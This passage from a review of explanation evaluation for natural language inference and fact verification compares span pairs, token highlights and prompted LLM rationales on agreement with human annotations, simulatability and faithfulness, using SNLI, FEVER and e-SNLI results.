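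#### Agreement and simulatability can diverge

Span pairs do well on both measures, but a higher agreement score does not reliably come with a larger gain in simulatability. For BERT on SNLI, span pairs based on attention had by far the best interaction-level agreement but, in both formats, the smallest gain in simulatability of the three techniques. With markers, for instance, the gain was 2.0 points, compared with 3.2 for Shapley values and 4.2 for layer-wise attention attribution.

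Single tokens chosen with Shapley values are an even clearer case. For BART on SNLI, their token-level agreement was more than seven points below that of random tokens. But with markers, they improved the second model's F1 score by 8.3 points, the largest gain in any of the tests. So at least one of the two measures must be a poor guide to what readers would think of these explanations.

#### Hidden signals in the choice of words

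An explanation can help a second model by revealing the first model's prediction. Sun and colleagues note that written explanations can leak the label in this way. They consider their own explanations safe because these contain only words from the input.

Treviso and Martins' jointly trained explainer is a counterexample. It also sent only words from the input, but the machine reader recovered the classifier's prediction from them 93.5% of the time, compared with 58% for people. The choice of words can work as a code that a trained model can decode but a person can't. On validation data, the machine reader succeeded 80.7% of the time when the explainer had no access to the classifier's prediction during training, and 97.5% when it had full access by the end of training.

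Sun and colleagues did not train their explanations to help the second model, so any leak is probably much weaker. But they calculated the attribution scores from a model that had already processed the input. The second model could also learn from its training set how the highlighted words relate to the predictions, whereas human readers normally have no such training.

The explainer that works best for a machine reader sometimes also works best for people. Treviso and Martins found this with film reviews, where their jointly trained explainer was the best for both kinds of reader and people chose the same label as the classifier 96.75% of the time. A few strongly positive or negative words can reveal a review's sentiment. In SNLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, the same approach produced the worst results for people.

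Even a perfect measure of simulatability would not measure plausibility. Suppose a classifier labels every hypothesis containing "nobody" a contradiction, whatever the premise. An explanation that highlights "nobody" would make the classifier's predictions easy for a person or a model to anticipate, but a reader who compared the premise and hypothesis would often find it a poor reason for the label.

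## Agreement and faithfulness

An agreement score compares an explanation with the annotators' reasons, so it cannot show which words the model used. Suppose a classifier has learned to label every hypothesis containing "sleeping" as a contradiction. Given the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two women are sleeping", annotators would mark "running" and "sleeping". An explanation that ranked these two words first would have an AP of 1, even though the classifier did not use "running" to make its prediction.

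A faithful explanation would rank "sleeping" first and give the other seven words a score of zero. With those seven in random order, its expected AP is 0.75, so the unfaithful explanation scores higher. But 0.75 is well above chance (0.43), because people also mark the word that triggers the shortcut. A shortcut can therefore go unnoticed even when the explanation is faithful.

A faithful explanation agrees even less with the annotation when the model's shortcut uses words that annotators could not mark, such as the words of the claim in FEVER's original annotations. If a model labels a claim refuted because it contains "did not", a faithful explanation has no words in common with the annotation.

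In ERASER's select-then-predict models, agreement can change while faithfulness does not. DeYoung and colleagues consider these models faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the selected text. On e-SNLI, training one of them on human rationales greatly improved its agreement, but its label F1 only rose from 0.903 to 0.917. On FEVER, the version trained without human rationales selected none of the gold evidence and still reached a label F1 of 0.718, compared with 0.719 for the version trained with them. The model could probably predict many of the labels from the wording of the claims alone.

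Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human judgements or gold labels to evaluate faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful unless they already understand the model, in which case they would not need the explanation. Gold labels also reflect what the model should do, whereas a faithful method must explain wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

### Testing faithfulness by removing words

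Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input and running the model again. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures, where p is the probability of the label the model originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the explanation)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(explanation alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's prediction depended on the words in the explanation. Low sufficiency scores are better because they mean that those words alone were nearly enough to produce the prediction.

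The invented probabilities from the Shapley example illustrate the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 with both "women" and "men", 0.40 with only "men", and 0.30 with only "women" or with neither word. An explanation containing only "men" has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.50. Adding "women" leaves comprehensiveness at 0.60 but improves sufficiency to 0.

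Sun and colleagues count changes in the predicted label rather than changes in probability. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.60 would not affect their score, because the label would stay the same. They replace words with a mask token, using up to three span pairs or, for the other forms of explanation, the same number of distinct tokens.

The paper's equation for sufficiency gives a point when the label stays the same, so higher scores would be better. But its description of the procedure refers to label changes, and its figure captions state that lower is better. The error is probably in the equation, but if the captions were wrong, the sufficiency ranking below would be reversed.

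### The trade-off between forms of explanation

The table shows how often each form had the best score across the 12 combinations of dataset, model and attribution technique. The sufficiency count for token pairs is 12 minus the two published counts.

| Explanation | Best comprehensiveness | Best sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 7 | 3 |
| Token pairs | 5 | 2 |
| Span pairs | 0 | 7 |

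Sun and colleagues attribute the low comprehensiveness of span pairs to context words that contribute little to the prediction. Because the number of tokens is fixed, each of these words takes the place of a more important one. The next table shows this for the running example, with a limit of four tokens and a dash for each masked word.

| Explanation | Input without the explanation | Explanation alone |
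|---|---|---|
| "women", "running", "men", "walking" | Two – are – / Two – are – | – women – running / – men – walking |
| "Two women" with "Two men" | – – are running / – – are walking | Two women – – / Two men – – |

Masking the four single tokens removes both conflicts between the sentences. Masking the span pair leaves "running" and "walking", so the model can still predict contradiction. The span pair is therefore less comprehensive, although it may be just as sufficient because "women" and "men" already conflict.

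Sun and colleagues attribute the better sufficiency of span pairs to their semantic coherence. Alternatively, whole phrases may do better because they are closer than scattered words to the text the model was trained on, whatever the phrases mean. The results on FEVER give this some support. Both kinds of pair struggled to beat their random baselines for sufficiency there, so the choice of spans seems to have mattered little, whereas single tokens consistently beat their baseline.

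Single tokens and span pairs always scored higher than random selections on comprehensiveness. In contrast, Ray Choudhury and colleagues found that their top three span pairs were much less comprehensive than their baselines. The two results are not directly comparable because they measured changes in probability and included human-marked spans in one of their baselines.

#### How much of the trade-off comes from the annotations

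Span pairs have low comprehensiveness but high agreement with human annotations. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off and suggest that the most faithful explanations may be less plausible to people.

The same context words could produce both results. SpanEx's high-level links contain whole phrases, so "Two" counts as a gold token in the running example even though it does not help explain the contradiction. Including "Two" therefore improves agreement but takes the place of a token that could have improved comprehensiveness. Under e-SNLI's instructions, workers would normally leave "Two" unmarked because it appears in both sentences, so including it would lower agreement. The trade-off might shrink or disappear if e-SNLI's highlights were the gold annotation.

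The agreement side of the trade-off is also uncertain, because span pairs no longer clearly score higher than token pairs when the scores are compared with chance.

Sun and colleagues see a similar trade-off for Shapley values, which did well on comprehensiveness but often poorly on interaction-level agreement. But attention was one of the two best techniques for the comprehensiveness of token pairs and span pairs, and it also gave both their highest interaction-level agreement on SNLI.

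### When agreement and faithfulness rise together

The older single-token results in ERASER show no such trade-off on e-SNLI. LIME, which agreed best with human rationales on both e-SNLI and FEVER, also had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The scores in the table are averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

| Method | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency | FEVER, comprehensiveness | FEVER, sufficiency |
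|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On e-SNLI, all four methods rank in the same order by agreement and by comprehensiveness. On FEVER, LIME scores highest on both, but attention and gradients are more comprehensive than random rankings despite slightly lower agreement.

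The order reversed on three other datasets in the benchmark. For film reviews, attention had the highest agreement of the three methods (0.417) and the lowest comprehensiveness (0.129), while LIME had the lowest agreement (0.280) and the highest comprehensiveness (0.187). The same happened on a reading comprehension dataset and a dataset of commonsense questions. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention may give plausible explanations that are not faithful.

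LIME and the Shapley values of Sun and colleagues also have an advantage in these tests because, like comprehensiveness, they depend on how the prediction changes when words are missing. Part of their lead may therefore come from this similarity to the test.

The two studies are evidence that agreement and faithfulness do not conflict in general. Whether they diverge depends on the attribution method, the form of explanation and the dataset, including what its annotators marked.

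### Removing the words people marked

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tested the human annotations by removing the words people had marked and measuring how much the model's prediction changed, rather than checking whether the model's explanation contained those words. They tested four versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa, a similar model with a different training procedure.

The researchers compared removing the annotated span pairs with two baselines. One removed a random span from each text, and the other removed one annotated span and one random span. Random spans matched the annotated ones in length, and the researchers divided each score by the number of tokens removed. If a model compared the same phrases as the annotators, removing an annotated pair should have a larger effect than either baseline.

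#### Results by label

The table gives average comprehensiveness on SNLI for the relations that should matter most to each label. The random span in the half-random baseline shown here came from the hypothesis.

| Label and relation | Low-level pairs | High-level pairs | Half-random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: antonym | 0.215 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Neutral: general term in the premise | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
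| Entailment: general term in the hypothesis | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| Entailment: synonym | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.076 | 0.042 |

The results are clearest for contradiction, where removing a low-level antonym pair had more than four times the effect per token of removing random spans. It also had far more effect than removing a low-level synonym pair from the same kind of input (0.009). Both kinds of low-level span are usually one word long, so length cannot explain this difference.

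Span length may explain part of the gap between low-level pairs and the baselines. The published scores include baselines only at the high level, where spans are longer. Dividing the drop in probability by the number of tokens favours short spans, because a probability can fall by at most 1 however many tokens are removed. For contradictions, multiplying the scores by the average number of tokens in a pair gives a total drop of roughly 0.5 for low-level antonyms and 0.8 for high-level ones. Comparing the baselines with high-level pairs is therefore more reliable, and human-marked pairs still score higher than the baselines there for contradiction and neutral.

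The half-random baseline in the table cannot rule out a shortcut based on the hypothesis alone, because it keeps the human-marked premise span and chooses the hypothesis span at random. A model that relied only on the hypothesis word "sleeping" would also react more strongly to an annotated pair than to this baseline. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also ran the opposite version, which chooses the premise span at random, and reported similar trends. That version is better evidence that the models used both texts.

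For entailment, the half-random baseline had a larger effect than the annotated pairs. This may be due to the test itself. If the premise is "Two women are running" and the hypothesis is "Two people are running", removing "women" and "people" leaves two identical texts, so entailment still holds. Removing only "women" from the premise leaves "people" without support. Removing spans that do not match can therefore damage an entailment more than removing a matching pair.

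The results for keeping only the annotated spans fit this explanation. On SNLI entailment pairs, low-level synonym spans had a sufficiency score of 0.011, compared with 0.029 for the half-random baseline and 0.032 for the random one. Lower scores are better, so the human-marked words preserved the prediction best.

#### High-level spans on FEVER

On FEVER, the most comprehensive relation between low-level spans was again one that should matter to the label, for all three labels. But high-level spans failed this test because the half-random baseline ranked first for every label.

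Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that the unnecessary words in these long spans explain the failure, because a conflict may depend on only one or two words. The result also affects how to interpret agreement scores on FEVER, since a method can closely match a high-level link without picking out the words that most affected the prediction.

The relevant relations ranked best in 64% of cases and in the better half in another 31%. These cases cover both datasets, both levels and three measures, including accuracy on the altered inputs.

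#### The link with annotator agreement

Removing pairs that all three annotators marked changed the predictions more than removing pairs marked by fewer. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models have the same inductive biases as humans, meaning both tend to favour the same kinds of evidence.

The number of available reasons could also produce this link. If two sentences conflict in only one place, all three annotators will probably mark it, and deleting it removes the contradiction. In the running example, annotators can choose between two conflicts, and deleting either one leaves the other, so the prediction may hardly change. Comparing only inputs with the same number of conflicts could test this explanation.

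They also found that the two BERT versions with poor accuracy on the annotated FEVER inputs relied least on the relevant words for refuted and neutral claims. They see this as further evidence that human reasons match the models' reasons. But the test measures the probability of the label the model predicted, even when that label is wrong. Removing the words that make a claim refuted won't necessarily weaken a mistaken prediction of "supported", so low accuracy alone could lower the score.

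The experiment is still good evidence that these models often depend on words that people consider important, particularly for contradictions. Agreement is therefore more informative on average, but it cannot show that a particular explanation is faithful.

### Whether human rationales are enough for a model

Human rationales can also fail tests of faithfulness. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested them on six datasets, including e-SNLI and FEVER, using a reversed sufficiency scale on which 1 is best. For a RoBERTa model on e-SNLI, human highlights scored 0.77, and keeping only the highlighted words significantly reduced accuracy.

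In one e-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" down on it in the hypothesis. The annotator highlighted those two words. Removing them almost eliminated the model's confidence in its prediction, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.999, but keeping only those words gave a sufficiency of 0.002 on the reversed scale. Carton and colleagues attribute the low sufficiency to the model's not having learned that the two words were enough for a contradiction.

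In one FEVER example, the annotation was incomplete. The claim was that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The annotator marked a sentence that gave the date but called the album "it", and did not mark the previous sentence, which contained the title. The marked evidence had a sufficiency of 0.005, so a faithful explanation might well have needed words the annotator had not marked.

#### Correcting for the model's default prediction

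A model can also prefer one label before it has read any text. Carton and colleagues' model had a strong bias towards neutral on e-SNLI, so even an empty explanation could preserve much of its confidence in a neutral prediction. They correct for this with the sufficiency of an empty input:

normalized sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of empty input) / (1 − sufficiency of empty input)

If an empty input scored 0.60, for example, a rationale with a sufficiency of 0.77 would have a normalized score of only 0.43. On FEVER, a similar correction removed most of the difference in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims, so that difference came mainly from the model's bias.

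#### Training on rationales alone

A model trained on full sentences may handle a few isolated words badly even when those words contain enough information. Carton and colleagues therefore trained another version of RoBERTa on rationales alone. This significantly raised accuracy on rationale-only text in e-SNLI.

The improvement is weak evidence that the highlights contain enough information, because their pattern also reveals the label. Under e-SNLI's rules, a model can learn that a rationale without premise words means the label is neutral. The highlights also cover close to 40% of the tokens in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral ones. Retraining also produces a different model, whose accuracy cannot show what the original model used.

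#### Differences between models

Sufficiency depends on the model as well as on the rationale. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested the same human rationales with four small language models. On e-SNLI, BERT's sufficiency score differed greatly from the other three models' scores. Across the tasks, removing the words around the rationale tended to lower BERT's confidence and raise that of ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size.

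Kamp and colleagues interpret sufficiency as a measure of how much the surrounding words affect a prediction. A poor score may mean that the rationale omits useful evidence or that the model handles incomplete sentences poorly. Masking the other words instead of deleting them gave similar results, so masking does not solve this problem.

Sun's thesis describes a test of faithfulness that does not require removing words. Researchers give a model a document that contradicts what it learned in training, such as one that names Accra where the model would otherwise answer Havana. If the model answers "Accra", it must have used the document, and a faithful explanation should highlight that word. Integrated Gradients and attention did poorly at identifying the text the model had used. The experiments used factual questions rather than SNLI or FEVER, where the label alone does not reveal which words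 the model relied on.

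## Rationales selected by large language models

Researchers can also get an explanation by prompting a generative language model to list the words or phrases that support a label. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it works for commercial models. But the model outputs text instead of attribution scores, which changes how researchers can compare its explanation with a gold annotation.

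### From quoted words to a score

BERT has a separate representation of each input token, so researchers can attach a score to each one, but a generative model can only refer to its input by writing more text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares three ways of doing this. The model can copy the whole input and put tags around the chosen spans, give the spans' positions as numbers, or quote the spans so that a program can search for them in the input. Tagging gave the most consistent results on the paper's four tasks, which did not include inference or fact verification, but it usually needs the longest outputs.

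A rationale selected by a large language model is a set of words without scores. Token F1 and IOU F1 need only this selection, but AP needs a ranking. In the running example, if a model names only "women" and "men" out of the four gold words, its token F1 is 0.67. Its AP would be 1 if "running" and "walking" came next and 0.73 if they came last, but the model has not ranked the words it left out. Researchers could ask the model for a ranked list, or repeat the question and rank words by how often it selects them. Neither ranking necessarily reflects how much each word contributed to the prediction.

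#### Repeated words

When a model selects a word that appears more than once, its score can depend on how many occurrences the scorer marks. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with the premise "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and the hypothesis "There are ten children playing". The human rationale for the contradiction is "Five" and "ten", while GPT-4 Turbo chose "children" and "ten". Because "children" appears in both sentences, the model's answer has an F1 of 0.50 if the scorer marks one occurrence and 0.40 if it marks both.

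Asking for a separate list from each text would solve this case, but not repeats within one text. For those, the model can add a number that identifies the selected occurrence. In Semin and colleagues' tests, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's F1 from 48.5 to 86.5 on an artificial task full of repeated phrases, but had no clear benefit on two ordinary tasks where most spans were unique.

For the same pair of sentences, Mistral-7B chose "Five children" and "ten children". Its token F1 is 0.67, but its IOU F1 is zero because each gold word makes up exactly half of the chosen phrase.

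#### Inexact quotations

Language models often correct small irregularities in text when they quote it. In one of Semin and colleagues' examples, the input contained "Saint - Gaudens" with spaces around the hyphen, but the model wrote "Saint-Gaudens", so an exact string search for the model's version finds no match in the input. FEVER evidence can have the same unusual spacing, as in "Lincoln – Douglas Debates".

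A model may also change the form of a word. If it answers "women", "men", "run" and "walk" in the running example, the score depends on how the researchers treat "run" and "walk".

| Treatment of "run" and "walk" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Count them as mistakes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accept them as close matches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Another option is to discard invalid answers entirely. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) did this in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, a study of 186 Czech and Slovak claims. The worst model gave invalid answers for 61.8% of the claims. The researchers warn that discarding these answers may remove the harder claims and inflate a model's score.

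Semin and colleagues prevent misquotation with a method called LogitMatch. While the model writes a quotation, LogitMatch allows only tokens that continue a passage in the input. Every quotation is therefore exact, though it may appear in several places in the input.

#### Lists of different lengths

Some models list two words and others ten, which affects F1 even if they agree about which words matter most. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore used two prompts, one that set no number of words and one that asked for as many words as the human rationale contained. The second prompt makes comparisons fairer but gives the model the length of the human rationale.

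Jarolím and colleagues instead match each predicted span with at most one gold span, choose the matches that give the highest total F1, and average the F1 scores of the matched spans. They do not penalize a model for listing more or fewer spans than the annotator. If each gold span were a single word, this rule, as described, would give a perfect score to a model that listed every word separately.

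### Agreement with e-SNLI and FEVER

Fayyaz and colleagues tested five models on 300 e-SNLI pairs and 300 FEVER claims. They gave each model both texts and the correct label, and asked it for the words most important for understanding how the texts were related. For FEVER, the model had to choose words from the evidence. They also calculated attribution scores for the three open models and selected the same number of top-ranked words. They repeated the tests after fine-tuning these three models on 5,000 labelled examples from each dataset, without human rationales.

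The table shows token F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, with the number of words set by the human rationale.

| Model | e-SNLI, prompted | e-SNLI, gradient × input | FEVER, prompted | FEVER, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.08 | 40.45 | 26.24 | 36.36 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 35.29 | 42.70 | 26.45 | 39.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.65 | 35.43 | 20.89 | 31.01 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 44.33 | 46.38 | 20.43 | 38.05 |
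| Llama-3-8B | 43.07 | 44.59 | 28.76 | 35.27 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 30.03 | 49.22 | 32.58 | 36.30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.06 | – | 34.27 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.53 | – | 43.23 | – |
| Random words | 26.54 | 26.54 | 33.90 | 33.90 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution methods usually match human rationales better than prompting does, especially after fine-tuning. On e-SNLI, gradient × input scored 2 to 19 points higher than prompting for all three fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, prompting scored 10 points higher for Llama-2, and the two methods nearly tied for the other two models. With 300 examples, the standard error of a score could be as high as 2.9 points, so the smallest differences are inconclusive.

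On FEVER, the words that the open models selected when prompted scored below random words, and those from GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about the same as random. The gold annotation probably caused much of this. When the selected and gold lists have the same length, the expected F1 of a random selection equals the share of words that are gold, so given the random score, about a third of the words must have been gold. That share fits a gold annotation of whole evidence sentences better than one of a few important words, although the paper's FEVER example has a human rationale of only four words. The models also sometimes returned the wrong number of words or words that were not in the input.

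Equal list lengths also make it possible to compare these scores with agreement between people. If g is the share of gold words, Cohen's kappa for one input simplifies to:

κ = (F1 − g) / (1 − g)

Applying this to the averages gives GPT-4 Turbo a kappa of about 0.35 on e-SNLI and 0.14 on FEVER. DeYoung and colleagues' figures give an estimated kappa of about 0.49 between two e-SNLI annotators, so GPT-4 Turbo seems to have agreed with the e-SNLI annotators less than they agreed with each other. The version tested dates from April 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

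#### Later studies

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B for a label, exact quotations as evidence and a short explanation, in that order. On English e-SNLI pairs, the quotations had a token F1 of 0.595 for Qwen and 0.453 for Llama. The researchers counted input words as gold if they matched the wording of the annotators' written explanations, instead of using the annotators' highlights, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.

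They also had people rate a subsample and found a correlation of 0.67 between agreement and perceived plausibility. This supports using agreement as a proxy more directly than the SNLI and FEVER studies discussed earlier do. But a correlation of this size leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so a high score does not guarantee that people will find a particular explanation plausible.

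*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) tested tagging by prompting models to copy the premise and highlight the most important spans. Exact matches reached at most 30%, while average IOU reached roughly 70%. Evidently, the models often found about the right passage but chose different boundaries.

### Memory of public annotations

e-SNLI and FEVER have been public since 2018, so a model may have seen their annotations in training. It could then reproduce an annotator's choice without working out which words matter. Attribution scores are less exposed to this problem because their calculation does not involve asking the model for a rationale.

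Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, acknowledge that they cannot rule out such contamination for the public datasets they used. They collected new annotations for 104 claims from Climate-FEVER, a dataset of climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters agreed with these annotations only weakly, with kappas of 0.12 to 0.24, compared with an average kappa of 0.36 between two people.

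On English film reviews with public annotations, the models' kappas were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Contamination could explain part of the difference, but so could the task. The reviews are short and contain obvious positive or negative words, whereas the climate claims are often ambiguous and come with five pieces of evidence.

Unusually high agreement with human rationales does not prove that a model saw them during training. In Jarolím and colleagues' study, two models reached F1 scores of 55 and 56 against one set of human annotations, while the two sets of human annotations scored 48 against each other. Paid annotators had marked the evidence for a new dataset, so the models are unlikely to have memorized these annotations. Discarding invalid answers may have raised the models' scores, but a model can also match an annotator's usual choices more closely than another person does.

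A better test would have new annotators highlight words in existing e-SNLI pairs under the original instructions. A model that had memorized the old highlights should agree with those more than with the new ones. If both groups of annotators followed the instructions in the same way, a model that had not memorized the old highlights should agree with both sets about equally.

### Justifying a label without relying on the words

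A model can learn from human writing what a good reason looks like and give one that played no part in its decision. Fayyaz and colleagues' agreement test cannot detect this because the prompt supplies the correct label, so the model, like an e-SNLI annotator, can explain the label without having to classify the pair.

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 could often select the words that justified a label, even though it was barely better than guessing at predicting the label itself. It labelled only 37.67% of the e-SNLI pairs correctly, with three labels to choose from, but its prompted rationales scored 19 points above random words.

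To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues put the model's predicted label in the prompt instead, masked the chosen words, and counted how often the prediction changed. Before fine-tuning, the test was nearly useless for Mistral and Llama-2, because masking the whole e-SNLI input never changed their predictions. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI predictions that changed after fine-tuning.

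| Masked words | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted rationale | 16.33 | 33.00 | 22.33 |
| Random words | 27.00 | 26.67 | 28.33 |
| Gradient × input | 41.33 | 46.00 | 46.00 |
| Human highlights | 50.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

For Mistral and Llama-3, masking the words the model had named changed fewer predictions than masking random words. Some answers contained too few usable words, which would reduce the effect of masking them. But masking the words humans had highlighted changed about half of the predictions, so the models depended on words that people consider important and often did not name them.

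Brandl and Eberle reached a more favourable conclusion. In their tests on film reviews and news articles, masking the first few words of a model's own rationale reduced the model's confidence more than masking the top words from attribution methods. However, they had ordered the words in each rationale by searching for those whose masking reduced confidence most, which favoured the rationales. Masking the same words in random order had a weaker effect.

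In the same study, attribution methods often gave the highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the input. Researchers who compare attribution scores with human rationales therefore need to exclude tokens that annotators could not have marked.

Banerjee and colleagues provide further evidence that the request influences which words a model selects. They gave models translated inputs and asked for the explanation in either the input language or English, but the evidence always had to be quoted from the input. For Llama on Chinese e-SNLI pairs, switching the explanation to English raised agreement with the human rationale from 0.129 to 0.379, while accuracy hardly changed. However, the share of predictions that changed when the researchers masked the evidence fell from 0.635 to 0.573, which means the selected words were less necessary for the model's prediction.

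This pattern was not universal. For Qwen on the same Chinese pairs, switching to English lowered both scores.

### Span pairs and current models

None of these studies asked a model to link words or phrases between two texts, so all their scores are for single words or spans. The direct comparison of single tokens, token pairs and span pairs on SNLI and FEVER used only BERT-base and BART-base for its findings on agreement, faithfulness and simulatability.

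Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested a few other BERT and RoBERTa models, but these were also small classifiers. Sun's later work on larger models evaluates token highlights or uses span pairs to guide written explanations, as in CLUE. No one appears to have published a test of interaction-level agreement for a current large language model.

The results for small models may not carry over to large language models. Most of these process text from left to right, so if the premise comes first, the hypothesis words can attend to the premise words but not the reverse. Averaging the attention in both directions, as Sun and colleagues did for BERT, would then average the weight in one direction with a zero. A larger model may also be better at naming linked phrases when asked, whether or not it used them to reach its answer.

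#### An experiment that would fill the gap

Researchers could run this test on a current open-weight model, where they could calculate attribution scores as well as ask for explanations. They would need new premise–hypothesis pairs and new claims with evidence, written after the model's training cutoff. Three people would link phrases in each pair under SpanEx's guidelines. The researchers would also score the model on SpanEx to measure any advantage from public annotations.

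The model would first label each input without explaining it. In a separate prompt, it would receive its predicted label and list pairs of spans, ranked so that AP can be computed. Each pair would contain one exact quotation from each text, with a number to show which occurrence is meant if a phrase is repeated. Phrases without a counterpart in the other text, such as "to catch a bus", would go in a separate list.

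The researchers would also extract span pairs from the same model's attribution scores, using the same number of pairs and similar span lengths. Both kinds of explanation would need two baselines: random span pairs of the same lengths, and the explanation's own spans with the links shuffled. The researchers would score each annotator against the other two in the same way.

Finally, the researchers would mask each named pair and compare the effect on the prediction with that of masking random pairs of the same length. The prompted pairs might match the new annotations much better than the shuffled ones but have no more effect than random pairs when masked. The model would then be good at linking phrases as people do, but there would be no evidence that it used those links to choose its label.
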